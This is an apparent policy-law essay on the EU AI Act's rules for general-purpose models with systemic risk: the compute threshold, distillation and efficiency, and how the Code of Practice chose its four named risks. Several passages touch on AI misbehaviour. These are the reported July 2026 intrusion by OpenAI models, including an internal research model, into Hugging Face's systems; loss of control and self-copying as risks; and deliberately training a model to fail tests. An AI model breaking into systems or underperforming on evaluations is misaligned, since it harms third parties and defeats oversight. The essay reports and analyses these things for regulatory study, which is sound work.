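The one-third rule spares small firms obligations they could hardly meet, but it does not cover dangerous modifications that use little compute. Someone with access to a model's parameters can train it to stop refusing harmful requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute, and under the guidelines that person does not become a provider. The original provider has to consider this possibility when it assesses the model's risks, but by then it may have no way to withdraw copies of the model.

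### What classification triggers

Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke unwanted behavior, and to assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. The provider must also record and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack. The Act exempts providers of open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the model has systemic risk.

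These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Classification is all or nothing, so the provider of a model just over the threshold has the same statutory duties as the provider of one trained with a hundred times more compute. Carey objects that this abandons the principle of matching duties to the level of risk. The objection is partly right, but a provider that must assess and reduce risks has more to do when its model poses more of them. Carey puts the number of models above the threshold in 2025 at about 25, all from private companies.

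### Models that stay inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) therefore asks whether the Act covers models that a company never releases, and warns companies not to assume that it doesn't.

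The first argument against coverage is based on the definitions. A provider's duties arise from placing a model on the market, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An experimental model that only its developers use seems to fit this exclusion.

Recital 97 is the best argument that the duties cover unreleased models. It would exempt a company's own model only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and nobody's rights are affected. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The notification rule supports the same reading, since a provider may have to give notice before it has anything to sell. However, a recital cannot create a duty that the articles leave out, and Recital 97 also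 repeats the exception for research before release.

Whether the law covers an unreleased model may depend largely on how the company uses it. The argument for coverage is fairly strong if engineers use the model every day to write the code of a product that Europeans buy, because that use goes beyond research. The argument is weaker for a model still being tested, even though such a model can evidently do damage outside the company. The research exception seems to be based on the idea that an unreleased model can't hurt outsiders, which is no longer a safe assumption.

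### Risk in the model and risk in the system

Carey's more basic objection is that the Act regulates systemic risk in the model, while the harm appears in the systems built on it. A company that builds a chatbot on the model may have only transparency duties, such as marking the output as artificial, unless the chatbot falls into a high-risk category. A system can therefore count as low-risk under the Act even though it contains a model classified as posing systemic risk.

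Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* gives a good reason to start with the model, which may be risky before anyone knows how others will use it. The paper compares it to a jet engine that can go into many kinds of aircraft. If a model writes insecure code, its provider can correct the fault once, whereas the firms that built on it might have to do so hundreds of times and may lack the access or skill. Carey accepts part of this, and warns that heavier duties further down the chain could overwhelm small companies. But the provider can't foresee every use. The hiring tools described earlier may do serious harm together even if tests of the model found only a slight bias.

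The 2026 Omnibus narrows the gap somewhat. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises systems that form part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the EU's platform law. It can demand information, inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. It can impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover to force a company to comply. One office can now examine both the GPT models and ChatGPT, and trace a problem from one to the other.

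But these changes mostly concern who supervises a system. They do not address Carey's main complaint, that a system gets no extra duties when the model inside it poses systemic risk. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that national authorities supervise most systems built by companies other than the model's provider. The hundreds of firms with similar hiring software would therefore mostly remain outside the AI Office's reach. The Office's power over a provider's own systems also has exceptions, including systems used in critical infrastructure, which is Carey's example of where even a model below the threshold could pose systemic risk.

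The Omnibus regulates AI systems directly in one area. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. It applies regardless of the model's training compute or how far it is from the frontier. Fake nude images fit poorly into the definition of systemic risk, and legislators addressed them without using that definition.

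## Does training compute measure the risk?

The compute threshold tracks risk only if more training compute makes a model more capable, a more capable model is more dangerous, and a more dangerous model does more harm across society. The evidence for the first step is fairly good, but it is weaker for the other two.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for compute thresholds, yet calls training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because every step from compute to harm is an imperfect correlation. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the correlation is 0.8 at each of three steps, where 1 would be perfect. If the relationships are linear and each stage depends only on the one before, the correlation between compute and harm is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in harm between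 models (0.51 squared).

### From compute to capability

When developers train a language model with more compute, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls along a fairly smooth curve that researchers call a scaling law. Performance on practical tasks usually improves as loss falls, but less smoothly. Heim and Koessler mention tasks on which larger models did worse for a while, and abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. A company may therefore forecast the loss of its next model quite well without knowing whether the model will be able to break into a bank's computers.

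When companies keep their training compute secret, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates it from their models' benchmark scores, using the relationship between scores and compute in models where it knows both. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is decent, since training compute can differ between models by factors of thousands, but it is not accurate enough near a legal threshold. For example, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A provider knows its own total, but outsiders who want to check it may have to infer compute from capability, which is the reverse of what the law does.

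Epoch fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, and did not use them for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So compute predicts capability fairly well among similar models of about the same age. Most of the criticism concerns comparisons between older and newer models, or between models built differently.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between training compute and risk changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. She looked at a public leaderboard for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Over two years, the average of each day's best score rose from about 39 to about 77 per cent. She attributes the rise to better training data and methods.

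Some of Hooker's examples compare numbers of parameters, though, and a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. The older BLOOM 176B has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B. But Llama was trained on some 15 trillion tokens, against roughly 370 billion for BLOOM, so by the usual formula Llama took nearly twice as much compute. Her comparison of Llama 3 8B with Falcon 180B is stronger, because Falcon took about five times as much compute as Llama and still performed worse.

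OpenAI's GPT-5 is a later and more prominent example. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, its final training run probably took less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which came out a few months earlier. This was partly because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training, the long first stage, to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models.

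Ranking GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by training compute would put them in the wrong order, but this doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, counting experiments, and expected GPT-6 to need a larger final run again. GPT-5 is presumably also still above 10^25 FLOP.

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute towards the total, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent. Apart from a small robotics model, the largest addition they knew of was about 14 per cent. The EU chose to count later training as well. That choice looks better now that companies put more of their effort into that stage.

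Reasoning at run time is harder to count in the total. A company can let a finished model write out its steps, or produce fifty answers and pick the best, and neither counts as training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training, including methods like these, can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. With gains of that size, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could perform like an unimproved one trained with 1 to 4 × 10^25. Heim and Koessler answer that larger models benefit too, so the ranking of models should stay mostly the same, and that such methods are unlikely to make a model perform like one several generations later. GPT-5 is some evidence that they can close smaller gaps.

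In distillation, developers train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher". The compute used to generate those answers counts towards the student's total, but it can be a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the teacher. A model needs about two operations per parameter to produce each token. Generating 100 billion tokens of training text with Llama 3.1 405B would therefore take about 8 × 10^22 operations, or 0.2 per cent of that model's training compute. The student could learn much of what the teacher can do and stay far below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor and control AI chips, counts distillation and run-time reasoning among the main threats to compute-based rules.

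### A fixed threshold when training gets cheaper

Better methods also reduce the compute that developers need for the same result. If a capability takes C operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes:

C ÷ g^t

Suppose a capability takes 10^25 operations and the requirement falls threefold each year. After three years, the capability takes 10^25 ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23 operations. If the requirement instead falls sixfold each year, the capability takes 10^25 ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10^22 operations, after the same three years. That is less than half the 10^23 operations above which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose.

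In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that renting chips for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. At the same chip prices, achieving the same capability three years later would cost about $260,000 if the compute needed fell to a third each year, and about $32,000 if it fell to a sixth each year.

Nobody knows the rate with much precision. Doubling the assumed rate from threefold to sixfold a year makes an eightfold difference after three years. When Heim and Koessler wrote, only a few papers had studied the question, and researchers disagreed about which measure of performance to hold constant and whether to measure it before or after fine-tuning. The rate for predicting text could differ a lot from the rate for finding software flaws. A few large breakthroughs may also account for much of the progress, in which case the average over past years is a poor predictor of the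 next three years.

Other evidence suggests that capabilities spread quickly, whatever the exact rate. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that anything the best models can do is likely to be available within a year in open models that anyone can download and run. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag for cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

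Whether the Commission should lower or raise the threshold depends on what the threshold is for. If the aim is to cover every model that could, say, help an amateur make a virus, the threshold has to fall as training gets more efficient. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and those keep using more compute, so the threshold has to rise if it is to keep covering only the frontier. Heim and Koessler read the Act the second way. A threshold that stays at 10^25 gradually fails at both aims, because it covers more and more models far behind the frontier and misses small new ones that can do what GPT-4 did.

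They suspect a misunderstanding behind the Act's instruction that the Commission consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it updates the threshold. Cheaper chips let more companies afford 10^25 operations, but don't change what those operations can produce. They add that even if a capability becomes cheaper to develop, society may learn to cope with it, for example by fixing the software flaws that older models could find. The threshold might then need to fall more slowly than efficiency alone would suggest, or not at all.

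### From capability to danger

Hooker asks readers to imagine two models trained with the same compute, only one of which has had safety training. The model with safety training refuses to help with a cyberattack, while the other doesn't refuse.

The danger also depends on who uses a capability. If a model can find flaws in a bank's software, the bank's security team can use it to repair them, and a thief can use it to break in. Heim and Koessler point out that the balance between such uses depends on how many people want to do harm, how skilled they are, and how well institutions cope. More capable models also tend to be more accurate, so harm from mistakes may fall while harm from misuse rises. Heim and Koessler could not say which effect was larger, because the data did not exist.

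Some harms do increase with the size of a model. Hooker cites studies in which larger models produced more toxic text and were more likely to memorise rare, possibly private, details from their training data. But these effects appear in models far smaller than those the threshold covers, and they don't suddenly get worse at 10^25 operations. She also complains that none of the policies using such thresholds justifies its number.

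Negotiators probably chose 10^25 because it was close to the frontier when they settled the rules. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the threshold. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that regulators act on such models because they might pose a high risk, not because anyone is sure that they do. The threshold therefore reflected the limit of experience with large models in 2023 and had no particular connection to danger.

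President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, set a separate, lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold, but Hooker saw no clear sign that it was more dangerous than its predecessors. She also noted that a developer could avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether compute thresholds suit biology. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, and their abilities depend more on data quality.

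### From danger to harm at scale

How far harm spreads depends largely on what people do with a model after training. Hacker and colleagues warn that a compute threshold can miss a small model built deep into critical infrastructure, and can include a huge one that hardly anyone uses. They describe four ways in which AI can cause systemic harm:

- one widely used model fails, and everything built on it fails too
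- several models fail together, for example because their developers trained them on similar data
- a model and a large online platform reinforce each other's effects
- an institution such as a police force builds a model's errors into its decisions

Training compute is a poor indicator of any of these. Suppose three investment firms each use their own trading model, trained with 3 × 10^24 operations on the same market history. All three models respond to the same signal by selling, and prices collapse. Each model is below the threshold. Their combined compute wouldn't measure the risk either, because the danger comes from the models' similarity.

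Heim and Koessler's partial answer is that people will probably use more capable models more widely and rely on them more. That is plausible for the leading chatbots but less convincing for an open model, which may spread because it is free and runs on an ordinary computer. Hooker adds that many products combine several models, or give a model tools and let it interact with others, so the product can do more than any of its parts. She wrote in 2024 that there was no guidance on whether to add up the compute of all the models in such a product.

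### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, not to decide how dangerous a model is. Most decisions about safeguards would rely on tests. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before it does a full risk assessment. They think Hooker overlooks this limited role for compute.

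Compute has practical advantages as a filter. A company can estimate the total before training starts, whereas it can't get test results until there is a model to test. This lets it protect the model against theft during training. A cloud provider can also confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model. Because 10^25 operations cost millions of dollars when Heim and Koessler wrote, most small firms and universities fell below the threshold.

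Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to disguise. With a given training method, a company that uses less compute gets a worse model, whereas it could deliberately train a model to fail a test. This part of their case has weakened most since 2024, because distillation and run-time reasoning can produce a strong model with less training compute. Heim and Koessler would call much of this ordinary progress rather than evasion, but a regulator relying on training compute misses the model either way.

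The filter's two kinds of error don't matter equally. If it picks out a harmless model, the provider has to do unnecessary evaluations, though it can try to rebut the classification. If it misses a dangerous model, perhaps nobody tests that model, even though the Commission has the power to designate it.

By late 2025, doubts about the threshold had spread beyond its early critics. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) says that compute "may quickly become a poor proxy for risk" and recommends that the AI Office reconsider it. Amazon and Microsoft, which both develop their own models, were among the organisations that supported the project, though the authors take sole responsibility for its conclusions. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged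 the Commission to update the threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so.

*The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation and Systemic Risk*, a paper from a 2024 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that developers should have to use uncertainty estimation, meaning methods that show how confident a model is in its answers. But these methods generally need extra computation, which might take a model over the 10^25 threshold, so a company could face heavier duties because it had made its model more trustworthy.

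Whether this happens depends on the method. One approach is to train several copies of a model and see how much their answers differ. If a company trains five copies with 4 × 10^24 operations each, and all five count as one model, the total is 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold. Another is to ask one finished model the same question many times, which adds nothing to the total because running a model for users isn't training. A company could also argue that its extra training falls outside recital 111, which counts methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". The dilemma mainly affects models whose total is already within a few multiples of the threshold.

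### How many models are above the threshold

Epoch lists 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the list's newest entries date from mid-2025. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch can't confidently rule them out. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that Epoch had found 24 by the end of 2024 and about 30 by April 2025, which may explain why lower figures, such as Carey's 25, still circulate.

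Many of the entries are uncertain. Epoch gives no compute figure for eight of the 33 and includes them because of their performance and their developers' resources. It lists Inflection-2.5 at exactly 10^25 because it assumed the model took at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor. The developer said the model used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would imply only 8.4 × 10^24. The list doesn't count fine-tuned versions of a model separately.

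Kumar and Manning forecast how these numbers will grow. They assume that the computing used for AI grows about fourfold a year, allocate 30 to 40 per cent of it to training models for release, and divide that between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the number of models above 10^25 was 45 by the end of 2025, 77 by the end of 2026, 117 by the end of 2027 and 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 103 to 306 for 2028.

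The actual counts for 2020 to 2023 all fell within the method's 90 per cent ranges, but this is weaker support than a test on new data would give, because the method was built using data from the same years. The number of models the EU regulates may also differ from the forecast, since some models will never reach the European market and companies may create others by modifying existing ones.

Raising the threshold tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26, would help for only about two years. Kumar and Manning expect 47 models above 10^26 by the end of 2027, about as many as they expected above 10^25 by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a similar rise, from around 30 models above 10^26 at the start of 2027 to more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 are about 10 and 80 models.

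Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest so far, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. The largest run on Epoch's list is xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models on the list with a compute figure reach it, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B do not. A regulator could announce the current threshold every three months so that companies would know which models were covered. This approach would keep the regulator's workload steady and fit the Act's relative definition, but it would share that definition's moving-target problem.

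### Other ways to classify models

Heim and Koessler rated some of the alternatives in 2024. The ratings are their own judgements, which they call a first pass.

| Measure | How well it tracks risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evading it | Available before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
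| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Capability tests are the most obvious replacement for training compute because they avoid having to infer capability from compute. But a good score proves only that a model can do the task in the test, and a bad score proves less, since a small change in the wording of a question can change the result. Benchmarks also stop being useful for comparing the leading models once they all score close to 100 per cent.

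Epoch's Capabilities Index reduces this last problem by combining results from many benchmarks into one score, which allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. A cut-off set a certain distance below the best score would match the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities more closely than any compute threshold. However, the index measures general ability. A model with middling results in most subjects but exceptional skill in virology would get a middling score, and safety training might not change the score at all.

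Effective compute adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the training methods. If a company uses 5 × 10^24 operations and its methods are four times as efficient as those behind a reference model, the effective compute is 2 × 10^25. This would deal with much of the efficiency problem if people could agree on the factor of four. Companies have the data to estimate that factor for their own models, but regulators mostly don't, and Heim and Koessler advised against using effective compute in regulation for now.

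Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released that year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. An index is harder to evade than a single number, but someone has to choose the weights. A percentile covers the same share of models whether the year's releases are harmless or dangerous, and a company couldn't be sure whether its model was covered until its competitors had released theirs.

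The number of users indicates better than any of these how far harm could spread, which is why the Joint Research Centre's study of reach proposed it as a criterion. It would include a popular chatbot of ordinary ability but miss a model that only a few power companies use to run the electricity grid. Nobody can count the users of an open model once people have copied it to their own machines. A model can also do damage before it has any customers, as OpenAI's internal research model did at Hugging Face.

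## Who decides which risks count as systemic?

Article 3(65) lists what a systemic risk might damage, such as public health or fundamental rights, but doesn't name any particular risk. Recital 110 gives non-exhaustive examples, which cover "any actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" in a range of areas, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First draft of the general purpose AI code of practice* (2024). The recital first lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to public health, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then adds dangers that international bodies had already identified, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, models that escape human control or copy themselves, bias, disinformation, invasions of privacy, and chain reactions that could affect a whole city.

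The recital doesn't rank these examples, so a provider that used it as a checklist would have to investigate nerve gas and offensive stereotypes with equal care. Legislators left the sorting to the Code of Practice, which under Article 56 has to identify "the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level". The AI Office selected thirteen outside experts to write the Code.

### How the list changed between drafts

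The AI Office published the first draft of the code of practice for general-purpose AI on 14 November 2024 (CSIS, *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*). The draft listed six types of systemic risk (Mondaq, *EU unveils first draft of general-purpose AI code of practice*) and left room for others, such as risks to public health (DLA Piper, *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*). The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reduced the six types to five, and the final text of July 2025 has four.

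| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Yes | Yes | Only an example to consider |

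In the second draft, the experts explained how they had chosen the risks. They started from Article 3(65) and looked for harms that develop quickly, set off other harms, are hard to reverse or can be severe even when only a few people cause them. They also considered whether major international reports recognised the risk, whether providers could meaningfully assess it themselves, and whether earlier work had shown that it could be at least partly assessed.

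Large-scale illegal discrimination was among the risks selected. One of the draft's examples was the widespread use of models in important automated decisions, as in the earlier hiring case.

Below the five selected risks, the draft listed other risks that providers had to consider but did not automatically have to treat as systemic. These included invasions of privacy, fake nude images and "single points of failures" caused by reliance on a small number of models. Single points of failure are close to what systemic risk means in finance, but the final list of risks no longer names them.

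The experts invited comments on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) until 30 March 2025. Carey points out that they had by then moved risks to fundamental rights into a group "for potential consideration".

### What a provider must look for

The final list is in Appendix 1 of the Code's safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The appendix starts with five broad types of risk, taken from Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then describes what makes such a risk systemic. Three characteristics are essential, and they simply repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). Six others contribute:

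- the risk increases with the model's capabilities
- it increases with the model's reach
- it can materialise faster than people can respond
- it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions
- its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse
- a small number of people or events can cause disproportionate harm

The appendix doesn't specify how many of the six a risk needs, or how much each counts. But it names four risks that a company following the chapter must always treat as systemic:

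- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents possible, for example by making it much easier to obtain a weapon.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks possible, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

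The provider also has to look for other risks. It first lists the risks its model might pose, based on the five types. To do this, it must draw on the appendix's examples, which include privacy, discrimination, the environment, democratic processes and concentration of power. It must also consider past incidents and near misses, experience with similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office and the scientific panel. It then examines each risk's characteristics and possible sources, and decides which risks are systemic. For those and the four named risks, it works out scenarios in which the harm could happen and analyses how serious each risk is.

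Suppose the provider of the hiring model follows this procedure. Discrimination goes on the first list because it is among the examples. The risk clearly increases with reach, since more applicants are rejected when more employers use the model. But the provider must also decide whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and the evidence is mixed enough to support either answer. If it decides that the risk isn't specific to them, it can stop there unless new information changes its view. It doesn't have that choice with weapons, where it must develop scenarios even if the model performs very poorly in chemistry and biology.

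Like discrimination, fake nude images are among the appendix's examples, so a provider must consider them but may conclude that they aren't a systemic risk. xAI, whose chatbot Grok produced such images in large numbers, has signed this chapter.

This partly addresses Karathanasis's worry that providers might exploit a vague definition. According to Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy*, he assessed the Code's categories by asking, among other things, how a risk affects markets and society, whether it can spread, and how much it depends on context. The categories he examined still included discrimination. Under the final text, a provider that follows the Code can still argue that discrimination falls outside the definition, but not that cyber offence does.

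### The dispute over fundamental rights

Carey thinks rights lost their place because the Act left the details to technical experts, who tend to favour risks they can measure and model. He also cites a March 2025 Tech Policy Press article whose title calls human rights "universal, not optional" and the Code "faulty".

His explanation is only partly convincing, because discrimination is one of the easier harms to test for. A tester can give a model the same job application a thousand times under different names and compare the scores. Nobody has a test this simple for whether people will lose control of a model, yet loss of control stayed on the list. When the experts wrote the second draft, they had also considered whether providers could assess each risk, and they included discrimination.

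Carey's objection is stronger if it is about the step from a test result to a violation of rights. Suppose the test shows that applicants with foreign-sounding names score three points lower out of a hundred. Some may miss out on a job as a result, but that depends on how employers use the scores, which the provider may not know. Discrimination law and any justification the employer can offer then determine whether the difference is illegal. A provider can therefore measure the bias in its model fairly precisely and still not know how many people's rights that bias will violate.

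The final text doesn't explain why discrimination moved down. It mentions the types, nature and sources of the risks, and "international approaches". But those approaches can't be the reason, because recital 110 includes bias among the risks they had identified. The most plausible legal reason is that discrimination may not be specific to the most advanced models.

A short list also has practical advantages. Each systemic risk leads to a full analysis, usually with outside evaluators as well as the provider's own. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating a model for most systemic risks. At 20 days each, one team would need 80 business days, or about four months, to examine the four named risks one after another. Thirteen risks would take 260 business days, a full working year, and the provider might well have released another model by then. It could hire more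 teams, but under the Code they should have real expertise in each risk, and few people do.

A long list would also strain the regulator's staff. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Soares (2026) reports that the AI Office has 38 people on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. Leaving discrimination off the list doesn't make it legal. According to the Code, other EU laws complement it, although those laws may not cover the combined effect seen in the hiring case.

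These reasons support a short list, but they don't show which risks should be on it. A list with discrimination instead of manipulation would be just as short. Manipulation might even be harder to assess than discrimination, because a provider would have to find out whether a conversation changed someone's beliefs, and whether it did so by legitimate persuasion.

The Code's precautionary principle also makes it hard to exclude a risk just because the evidence is poor. Samwald and colleagues write that precaution matters particularly when scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". They seem to have applied this to loss of control, for which there was little direct evidence in 2025. By the same reasoning, poor evidence shouldn't disqualify risks to rights.

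### A longer list from the research literature

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, which Uuk and colleagues published in November 2024, shows how much longer the list could have been. They systematically reviewed the academic literature and grouped the large-scale harms it described into 13 categories of systemic risk, with 50 sources of that risk. The categories include environmental harm, structural discrimination and failures of governance as well as loss of control. Carey cites the taxonomy as evidence of how far the term now extends beyond its financial meaning.

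The two lists have different purposes. A literature review shows which harms researchers have written about, not how likely each one is. A subject may appear often because it is easy to study or because funders are interested in it. Uuk and colleagues also didn't have to ask whether a company could test its model for each risk. The Code had to give companies steps they could carry out, so it makes sense that its list is shorter.

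The Code's list of sources is much closer in length to theirs. Appendix 1 names 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors that might give rise to systemic risk, 37 in all. The tendencies include discriminatory bias and hallucination. A provider therefore has to consider bias as a possible cause of systemic risk, even though discrimination is not one of the four risks it must always analyse.

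### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

The thirteen experts chaired or vice-chaired four working groups, and nine of them wrote the safety and security chapter. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests in the matter. It also gave them legal advice and organisational support.

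Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society took part. An opening consultation received 427 submissions, a survey on the first draft received 354, and a survey on the second draft received 336. The chairs also held workshops specifically for providers and met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies and organisations that had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Fewer providers examine the four risks, because the safety chapter is relevant only to the most advanced models.

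xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which it announced in July 2025 according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Meta has not signed any of the Code, as Soares confirms, and Alibaba is also missing from the Commission's list.

### Did the companies define their own risks?

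Carey argues that the Act delegated the definition of systemic risk to the people who create that risk, because companies helped write the Code and each company then identifies the risks of its own models. He compares this to online gambling, where another scholar found that codes of conduct could help an industry develop its own morality. The Commission's own publicity gives his argument some support. *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, a report from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, as calling the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs".

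However, the companies could only comment on the Code, while the independent experts decided what went into it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then assessed whether the Code was adequate. If it hadn't been, Article 56 would have allowed the Commission to make common rules. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has overlooked a systemic risk.

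Companies could still have influenced the list without writing it, because the experts asked whether earlier work had shown that a risk could be assessed. Much of that work came from the leading AI companies, which had already been testing whether their models could help with weapons and cyberattacks. A company's choice of research topics years earlier could therefore affect what the Code required. This is a weaker form of delegation than Carey describes, but neither independent chairs nor an adequacy assessment would prevent it.

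His point about each company judging its own models is stronger. The provider is the first to decide whether any risk beyond the four named ones counts as systemic, and it has a financial reason to keep its list short. The Commission can disagree, but it would have to notice the omission and then defend its own interpretation of a vague definition.

Companies that haven't signed the Code aren't bound by its list, but they must still comply with the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that they must demonstrate compliance in other ways, and the Commission can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros if they fail. Still, Meta never agreed that manipulation is a systemic risk, so it could argue that the risk fails one of the conditions in Article 3(65). The AI Office anticipated this problem in the second draft, noting that the definition had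 to apply uniformly to all providers, including those that didn't sign. It added that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines, but the list stayed in the voluntary Code.

Palumbo, whose work Hacker and colleagues summarise, raises a constitutional concern that would remain even if no company had taken part. The definition is so vague that whoever fills in the details makes political choices, and it isn't clear how much discretion the legislators meant to hand over, or to whom. Financial regulators also have discretion over systemic risk, but Palumbo thinks their clearer mandates and established indicators give their discretion a firmer democratic basis.

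The experts' independence doesn't answer this concern, because nobody elected them. They may also have had their own priorities, since being independent from companies doesn't make someone neutral about which harms matter most. One of the international reports used in the second draft to judge whether a risk was sufficiently recognised was an interim report on AI safety that Bengio chaired. This wasn't improper, since he is among the most cited researchers in the field.

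The Commission's assessment is a better answer, because the Commission is accountable to Parliament. But Parliament or the Council can block a change to the compute threshold, so the threshold is under tighter political control than the list of risks. Neither body had a comparable veto over the decision to name manipulation and leave out discrimination, although that decision involves values much more than setting the threshold does.

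The list reduced legal uncertainty for the companies that signed. They know they must examine four particular risks, so they can prepare tests and hire specialists in advance. It didn't reduce scientific uncertainty, since naming loss of control as a risk doesn't show how likely it is. It also settled a disagreement about values in practice, by guaranteeing attention to weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and mass manipulation while leaving discrimination and privacy to each provider's judgement. Someone had to set priorities, and a focus on harms that could kill many people is easy to defend, but the Code presents the list as the outcome of a risk classification without defending the priorities behind it.

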